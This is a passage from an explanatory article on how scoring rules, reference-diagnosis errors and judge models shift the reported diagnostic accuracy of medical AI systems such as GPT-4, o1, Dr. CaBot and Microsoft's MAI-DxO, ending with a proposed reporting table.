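But the specialists already knew the confirmed diagnosis, and they found it on 54% of the model's lists, almost the same share. If they were unwilling to call a list complete without that diagnosis, the comprehensiveness grade partly measures inclusion again. Counting the lists that earned one top grade but not the other would show how much the two overlap.

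*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) divides the reference list into plausible, highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses. It then measures what share of a model's entries are plausible and how many of the highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses the model lists. For the invented patient, suppose that the first four diseases are plausible, pulmonary embolism is the only highly likely one, and all except pneumonia are safety-critical. The comparison now includes Model C, which lists only pulmonary embolism.

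| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the confirmed diagnosis (sarcoma) | no | yes | no |
| Entries that are plausible | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Highly likely diseases covered | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Safety-critical diseases covered | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A and C get the same failing score when judged against the confirmed diagnosis, although C's list could lead a doctor to overlook a heart attack. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real output. When they rewrote patients' online questions as neutral medical descriptions, the models' lists became shorter and more plausible but covered fewer of the likely and dangerous diseases.

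This method works when a patient has no confirmed diagnosis, as with most questions people type into a chatbot. However, language models wrote the reference lists, so a disease they all overlooked would be missing from those lists, and a model that missed it would not lose marks.

### Dangerous diagnoses

Brodeur and colleagues looked only at the diseases a doctor must not miss. They used virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a programme for teaching clinical reasoning, and an earlier study's list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which three internists had verified. Eighteen of the 20 cases had at least one. With only the information from triage, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the lists from GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

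The interquartile range was 62% to 100%, so in roughly a quarter of the cases o1-preview left out more than a third of the dangerous diagnoses. Physicians also graded how well each answer about these patients set out its reasoning, and the model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. Explaining the reasoning well and remembering the dangerous diagnoses are evidently different skills, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference between the model and physicians in remembering those diagnoses.

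A proportion also falls only slightly when a list omits one diagnosis. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* uses a stricter rule, under which a list can't be graded complete if it omits any must-not-miss diagnosis. Both measures, like inclusion, need a limit on list length.

### All-or-nothing scoring of a differential

When a reference list has several correct answers, scorers have to decide how to grade a response that includes most of them. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The manual takes readers through each case in stages, from differential to treatment, and asks them to select every correct option. Medical students matched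 the models' written answers to those options. An answer got full credit only if it included all the correct options and none of the incorrect ones.

Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of questions without a fully correct answer. For differentials, it often exceeded 80%. A press release from the hospital system Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reported that all the models "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time" and contrasted this with correct final diagnoses in more than 90% of cases. A list with five correct diagnoses and one omission counts as a failure, though a reader would naturally take the 80% figure to mean that four lists in five were useless.

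The study's accuracy figures look very different. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and a regression put differential questions only 8 percentage points below the reference group, which seems to be questions about diagnostic tests. These figures must include partial credit, because otherwise a failure rate above 80% would mean an accuracy below 20% on differentials. Suppose a question has eight options and a model decides correctly on each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is

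0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

so the same answers are 80% accurate by option and have a failure rate of 83%. All-or-nothing scoring is harshest on questions with many correct options, as differentials usually have.

There was still a real difference between the stages, with final-diagnosis questions scoring 13 points above the reference group and 21 points above differentials. Rao and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models settling on single answers too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't confirm this explanation, because a list with one disease too many fails in the same way as a list that is too short. No physicians answered the questions either. In the work by Li and colleagues, physicians gave markedly narrower lists than the models did, although they were replying to patients online and may have left out possibilities they had considered. The models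 tested by Rao and colleagues also ran without their optional reasoning settings, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Rao and colleagues combine the five stages into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy at each stage on a five-pointed radar chart and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart,

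score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy a at every stage scores a², so accuracies of 81% and 90% become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The published scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78. Rao and colleagues present this wider spread as a sign that ordinary accuracy hides differences between models, but squaring alone would produce most of it. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

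### The case for the confirmed diagnosis

A confirmed diagnosis comes with the case, whereas McDuff and colleagues had to recruit 19 specialists to judge the rest of the list. The confirmed diagnosis also doesn't depend on the grader's opinion. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, three judges rated whole differentials from "poor" to "excellent", partly because a useful list should leave out irrelevant diseases. They didn't know whether a doctor or Babylon's diagnostic system had written each list, but two of the three were in-house general practitioners, which makes their ratings harder to defend than a biopsy result.

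Expert lists are incomplete too. In the 1994 study, Berner and colleagues had experts review the programs' suggestions, and each program offered about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant but hadn't thought of themselves. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* gives credit only for diagnoses in a fixed reference list, so a relevant diagnosis missing from that list would lower a model's precision.

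Graders may also reward good writing. Buckley and colleagues had internists compare differentials by Dr. CaBot with those of the original CPC discussants, without telling them which was which. The internists rated Dr. CaBot's higher for overall quality and for the justification of each entry. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have mistaken Dr. CaBot's text for the human's. These ratings are useful evidence about the quality of an explanation, but a persuasive explanation can still lead to the wrong disease. Graders need the confirmed diagnoses to detect a model whose lists always look reasonable but never include what the patients have.

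Evaluators can reduce the reward for lucky guesses by asking models for probabilities. If a model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 diagnoses, about 70 of them should prove correct. To earn much credit for guessing the sarcoma, Model B would have to call it likely, and if it did the same for many ordinary patients, it would nearly always be wrong. This check needs only one confirmed diagnosis per patient, but it doesn't work on cases that a journal chose for their surprising diagnoses.

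### When the correct answer is uncertain

The confirmed diagnosis is a good standard only if it is right. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* points out that a single error-free test often doesn't exist, so researchers ask a panel of experts to agree on a diagnosis. The three specialists in the Shenzhen study agreed well on the main diagnosis, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.82. A larger group settled their disagreements, and the researchers excluded patients whose diagnosis remained in dispute. This makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the patients for whom a second opinion would matter most.

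In Dr. CaBot's test on rare diseases, 46 of the 72 reference diagnoses were only suggestions from records. The system matched the suggested diagnoses more often than the established ones, but not when only its first choice counted.

| | Established by evaluation (26) | Suggested from records (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Named anywhere in the differential | 50% | 72% |
| Named as the first choice | 46% | 46% |

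Nearly all the difference therefore comes from entries lower on the list. A match with a suggested diagnosis shows only that the system and the specialists agree, and they could be making the same mistake.

Errors in the reference diagnoses can also change which model scores higher. If a share e of them is wrong, p is a model's accuracy on the cases with a correct reference, and q is how often it matches a wrong one,

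reported accuracy = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong. A model with p = 90% that never matches a wrong reference would score 81%. A model with p = 85% that makes the same mistake as the specialists half the time would score 81.5%, even though it is less accurate on both groups of patients. A perfect model would score only 90%. As models approach perfect accuracy, a growing share of their apparent errors will be errors in the reference.

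Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting results separately according to how each diagnosis was established, as Buckley and colleagues did, but this leaves fewer cases in each group. With only 26 established diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for Dr. CaBot's score of 50% runs from about 30% to 70%.

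## How scoring choices move the headline figure

Even when every patient has a reliable confirmed diagnosis, evaluators can get very different accuracy figures from the same lists. GPT-4's lists for 70 CPCs are a good example because physicians graded them once and another team later reused the grades. Kanjee and colleagues published the first two figures below. The third comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), who counted every list with a Bond grade of 4 or 5.

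| What counts as a hit | Lists | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnosis in first place | 27 of 70 | 39% | 27% to 50% |
| Confirmed diagnosis anywhere in the list | 45 of 70 | 64% | 53% to 76% |
| Confirmed diagnosis, or something very close, anywhere in the list | 51 of 70 | 73% | 62% to 83% |

The choice of scoring rule alone moves GPT-4's accuracy by 34 points. The intervals show the sampling error, which is how much each figure might change if GPT-4 had faced a different 70 cases of the same kind. For an accuracy p on n cases, the margin either way is about

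1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which comes to 11 points for the first row. The gap between the first row and the last is three times as large. If two models had scored 39% and 73% under the same rule, their intervals wouldn't overlap, and almost anyone would conclude that the second model was better.

A larger test reduces sampling error but not the effect of the scoring rule. With 700 CPCs, the margin of error would be less than 4 points, but the gap between first-place accuracy and accuracy under the most lenient rule would probably still be about 34 points.

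An evaluator could also lower the cut-off to 3, the grade for a list with something closely related that might have helped. The published mean (4.2) and standard deviation (1.3) are possible only if between 6 and 15 lists got a 3. Counting those lists as hits would raise GPT-4's accuracy to between 81% and 94%.

The scoring choice also affects how GPT-4 compares with older software. Kanjee and colleagues write that its 64% compares favourably with two earlier diagnosis programs, which found the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of CPCs in a 2022 study. GPT-4 is far below that range on first-place accuracy, in the middle of it on inclusion, and above it once near misses count. Inclusion looks like the natural comparison, and GPT-4 was level with the older programs on that measure, not ahead. But Kanjee and colleagues also note that the 2022 study graded quality only as useful or not useful.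 If that study counted any useful list as a hit, the 73% would be the closer comparison.

### Category, diagnosis and first choice

The test of Dr. CaBot on 72 rare-disease referrals also produced three figures from one set of answers. A genetic counsellor compared each answer with the reference diagnosis, and Buckley and colleagues report the results at different levels of detail.

| What counts as a hit | All 72 referrals | The 26 letters that didn't mention the diagnosis |
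|---|---|---|
| Right broad disease category | 50 (69%) | 10 (38%) |
| Specific diagnosis or responsible gene | 46 (64%) | 8 (31%) |
| Correct diagnosis as the first choice | 35 (49%) | 6 (23%) |

The abstract uses the first row, describing Dr. CaBot as having "identified the working diagnosis" in 69% of cases. Most readers would take this to mean that Dr. CaBot named the particular disease, which it did in 64% of cases, or even that its leading choice was right, which was true in 49%.

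Here rank mattered more than level of detail. Requiring the specific diagnosis instead of the category removed only four hits, and requiring it in first place removed another 11. But for GPT-4 on 104 CPCs, requiring a match on the ICD-10 category instead of the chapter lowered the score by about 40 points. The counsellor's "category" was probably much narrower than a chapter.

The 49% figure seems to mix two matching rules. Among the 26 patients with an established diagnosis, Dr. CaBot's first choice was in the right category for 14 and was the specific diagnosis for 12 of those. Among the 46 with only a suggested diagnosis, its first choice was right for 21. The published total of 35 is 14 plus 21, so it appears to accept the right category for the first group. Requiring the specific diagnosis throughout would give 33, or 46%. A difference of two cases hardly changes how the system is judged,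 but the total is hard to interpret without knowing which count it includes.

### Comparing models on different measures

Evaluators rarely publish every measure for every set of cases, so readers comparing two models often have figures that don't correspond. Brodeur and colleagues report first-place accuracy and inclusion for o1-preview on 143 CPCs, but their figure for exact or very close diagnoses covers only the 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted.

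| What counts as a hit | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 39% of 70 | 52% of 143 |
| Anywhere in the list | 64% of 70 | 78% of 143 |
| Exact or very close | 73% of 70 | 89% of the same 70 |
| Exact, very close or potentially helpful | 81% to 94% of 70 | 98% of 143 |

In each of the first three rows, o1-preview leads by 13 to 16 points. That lead is less than half the 34 points by which the scoring rule moves GPT-4's own result. (Both models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long since overtaken them.)

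Comparing figures from different rows can make the newer model, o1-preview, look 12 points worse than GPT-4 (52% against 64%) or 50 points better (89% against 39%). The third row is the best evidence of progress because both models attempted the same cases and the cut-off was the same. In that row, o1-preview had 11 more hits than GPT-4, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.015).

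The study also reports 89% as o1-preview's median score in a separate experiment, where it answered questions about how to manage five patients and graders awarded points for each item in its plans. Physicians who used conventional references had a median score of 34%. allenlimd describes "89 percent versus 34 percent" as the study's most-quoted result. Both percentages are easy to mistake for the share of patients correctly diagnosed, but they are scores for management plans.

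Two top-1 accuracy figures for the same model can also be incompatible. For o1-preview, allenlimd quotes 66.3% on 101 CPCs that appear to be among the 143 on which the model scored 52%. If the grading was the same, o1-preview put the confirmed diagnosis first in 67 of the 101 cases but in only 7 or 8 of the other 42 (about 18%), even though its lists included the confirmed diagnosis in about 30 of those 42.

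Harder cases could lower both figures, but they probably don't explain why first-place accuracy fell so sharply while inclusion stayed above 70%. Different graders, or a different rule for what counts as first place, seem more likely explanations. Until the cause is clear, it isn't safe to compare either 66% or 52% with another model's top-1 accuracy.

### Near misses in the emergency department

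Brodeur and colleagues give only one measure for their 76 emergency patients, the share of lists with a Bond grade of 4 or 5. Each list had at most five diagnoses.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

These comparisons between o1 and the physicians are fair because the same graders applied the same limit and cut-off to everyone, but some reports describe the percentages inaccurately. In an eLetter, allenlimd mistakes the 67.1% for first-place accuracy. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* avoids that error but reports that o1 "got the correct diagnosis 67% of the time", which omits that close diagnoses also counted. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) accurately describes the diagnoses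 as "correct or close-to-correct".

We can only guess how much lower first-place accuracy would be. On the 143 CPCs, o1-preview ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 52% of cases and listed an exact or very close diagnosis in somewhere from 78% to 98%. If the ratio between those figures was similar for o1 on the emergency patients, o1 would have ranked the confirmed diagnosis first for roughly 36% to 45% of them at triage. The true figure may well be higher, because ordinary emergency patients tend to have more common diseases than CPC patients.

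The choice of which cases to count had a smaller effect. An earlier preprint by Brodeur and colleagues covered 79 patients, with triage scores of 65.8% for o1 and 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. The journal version covers 76 patients, and all three scores are higher. The second physician's score rose from 48.1% to 50.0% with the same 38 hits, because there were fewer patients in the total.

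In the preprint, one physician left two lists blank and o1 left one blank, and the researchers graded each of these as 0. Excluding them would have raised the scores slightly. Either policy is defensible, but with so few patients, each list accounts for 1.3 points of the score.

### One final answer instead of a list

In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85.5% of 304 CPCs, while physicians solved 20%. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the panel's work. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

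The 85.5% score on SDBench isn't directly comparable with o3's 84% top-10 accuracy on CPC-Bench, even though both tests draw on the same series of cases. SDBench differs from a top-10 test in three ways, which don't all shift the score in the same direction.

SDBench is stricter in that the system submits only one answer, so a correct disease in second place gets no credit. But it is more lenient about the match, since a near miss with a grade of 4 counts as correct.

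The information available to the system also differs, which could raise or lower its score. After the short opening summary, a system must request everything else from a second language model, the Gatekeeper. If it chooses its questions poorly, it can end up with less information than a model that reads the whole case presentation. It can also end up with more. The text in a CPC test stops before the discussant responds, so it normally excludes the result that settled the case, but the Gatekeeper will reveal even a decisive result to a system that orders exactly the right test. The Gatekeeper also makes up plausible results for tests that the hospital never did, so that a missing result doesn't become a hint.

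OpenAI's o3 took both tests without Microsoft's orchestration, which gives a rough idea of the combined effect.

| Test | What counts as a hit | o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CPC-Bench | Confirmed diagnosis first in a list of ten | 60% |
| SDBench | One final answer with a grade of 4 or 5 | 78.6% |
| CPC-Bench | Confirmed diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten | 84% |

The SDBench score is nearly 19 points above the model's top-1 accuracy, although both depend on a single leading answer. Accepting near misses, letting the model order tests and using a different judge may all have contributed to the gap, but their effects can't be separated using the two scores alone.

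The 85.5% also comes from the most elaborate version of MAI-DxO, in which several panels worked on each case and a final panel chose among their answers. A single panel with no budget limit scored 81.9%. A cheaper version scored 79.9%, and the abstract's claim that the system was four times as accurate as physicians is based on this version.

The physicians' average score of 20% needs equally careful interpretation. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care, to work on the 56 most recent cases. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and could not use search engines or other online medical information. This restriction made it harder to look up the published answers, but it also took away tools that doctors normally use for difficult cases. The best physician scored 41%.

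The AI systems attempted all 304 cases. This probably didn't exaggerate their lead, because they tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

In the study by McDuff and colleagues, unaided physicians had the confirmed diagnosis in their top ten in 34% of CPCs. The physicians in SDBench scored lower, but that doesn't mean they were worse doctors. A physician who listed the right disease fourth would have counted as a success in the earlier study and a failure in SDBench.

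### The 2026 version of the Microsoft study

*Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026, in which MAI-DxO now runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. According to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system scored 83.2% on the CPCs, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. The researchers added 325 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

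| | 2025 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | o3 | GPT-5 |
| Language model alone, CPCs | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| MAI-DxO, CPCs | 81.9% with one panel, 85.5% with several | 83.2% |
| Physicians without references | 20% | 22% |
| Physicians with references | not tested | 36% |

News reports summarised the result in two ways. The title of the article that quotes the abstract describes the tool as up to four times as accurate as the doctors, while Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes it as more than twice as accurate. Both are correct, since 83.2 divided by 22 is 3.8 and 83.2 divided by 36.1 is 2.3. The second comparison is more realistic because doctors can look things up.

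Giving physicians access to references therefore changed the headline figure far more than any change in the AI did. Physicians without references scored 22%, close to the 20% in the preprint, while those with references scored 36%. The ratio of the AI's score to the physicians' fell from about four to just over two, although the AI was roughly as accurate as before.

A ratio of accuracies also has an upper limit. If physicians score 36.1%, even a perfect system can be only 2.8 times as accurate. Comparing error rates gives a larger ratio for the same result. MAI-DxO was wrong in 16.8% of cases and the physicians in 63.9%, so the physicians' error rate was nearly four times as high. On the emergency visits, the system was 1.7 times as accurate as the physicians, and their error rate was 2.7 times as high as the system's. Publishing both accuracy percentages lets readers calculate either ratio.

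The 83.2% probably comes from a single panel, so the corresponding figure from 2025 is 81.9% rather than 85.5%, which would make the change a small rise instead of a small decline. The evidence for this is the similar cost savings. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone cost an estimated $8,400 per case and that the orchestration saved about $3,000 of it. In 2025, a single panel running on o3 reduced the estimate from $7,850 to $4,735, while the version with several panels saved less than $700.

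The scoring may have changed as well. In 2025 an o3 judge graded the answers and the cut-off was 4. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* describes a separate component that compares the final diagnosis with the reference, but gives neither the judge's model nor its cut-off. A change in either could matter when the scores are this close. When Nori and colleagues checked their judge in 2025, it disagreed with physicians on about 5% of the AI's diagnoses, which is more than the gap between any two of the MAI-DxO scores except the lowest and highest. Readers can't tell from the news coverage alone how much of a one- or two-point change is due to the system.

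According to Türkiye Gazetesi, the physicians again attempted only the 56 cases that Microsoft had set aside during development. The 83.2% can't be a simple share of 56 cases, since 46 correct answers would give 82.1% and 47 would give 83.9%, but it does fit 253 of 304. The two headline figures therefore seem to cover different sets of cases, as in the preprint.

Microsoft had more than one figure to choose from. Inc. Russia reports that MAI-DxO reached almost 87% on the CPCs with GPT-5.5, a newer model. Without the panel, GPT-5.5 scored 72%, lower than GPT-5's 78.9%, but it did better with the panel. On the emergency visits, it scored about 85% with or without the panel. On the CPCs, headlines about "GPT-5.5" and "Microsoft's system" could therefore give figures about 15 points apart for the same language model, cases and scoring.

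### A report that others can compare

An evaluator can prevent most of these misreadings by publishing a short table with the result. The example below uses the invented model whose judge accepted 320 of 400 lists. Physicians then checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. The first-place and near-miss results are also invented.

| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Cases | 400 consecutive CPCs with a differential diagnosis section; none excluded for length |
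| Information given | All text before the discussant's first response; no images |
| List length | Ten diagnoses requested; 9.8 on average after removal of duplicates (range 8 to 10) |
| k | 1 and 10 |
| Matching rule | Same disease under any name; if the confirmed diagnosis includes a cause, the answer must too; broader names don't count |
| Cut-off | Bond grade 5; results for grade 4 and above shown separately |
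| Judge | One fixed version of a language model, which reads the whole list; prompt and verdicts published |
| Judge's errors | For top-10: 3 of 60 accepted lists were wrong; 15 of 60 rejected lists should have passed |
| Top-1 accuracy | 232 of 400, or 58% (53% to 63%), before correction |
| Top-10 accuracy | 320 of 400, or 80% (76% to 84%), before correction; 81% (75% to 87%) after it |
| Exact or very close in the top ten | 352 of 400, or 88% (85% to 91%), before correction |

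The corrected top-10 figure has a wider interval than the uncorrected one because it includes the uncertainty from checking only 120 of the judge's verdicts, as well as the sampling error from having 400 cases. The uncorrected interval is narrower only because it assumes the judge makes no errors. That assumption can leave out a large source of error, since the judge in Hirosawa's study credited only 56% of a set of lists, while physicians credited 70% of the same set.

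Counts matter as much as percentages because they let a reader detect a changed denominator, as with the three missing emergency patients, or a total that combines two matching rules, as with Dr. CaBot's first choices. If physicians take part, the table needs a second column for their number of cases, list lengths and permitted references. With that column, readers could have seen immediately that the physicians' conditions changed between the two versions of the Microsoft study.

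Much of this is already common practice. For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues report the number of cases, the ten-entry limit, the judge model and its 86% agreement with physicians. The most useful addition would be to split the 14% disagreement into missed matches and false matches.

With the full table, a reader can choose the row that matches the figure they already have. They would compare GPT-4's 73% on 70 CPCs with the invented model's 88%, and GPT-4's 39% with the invented model's 58%. The cases would still differ, but the gap would be 15 or 19 percentage points. A reader who had seen only GPT-4's 39% and the invented model's 88% would have calculated a gap of 49 points.
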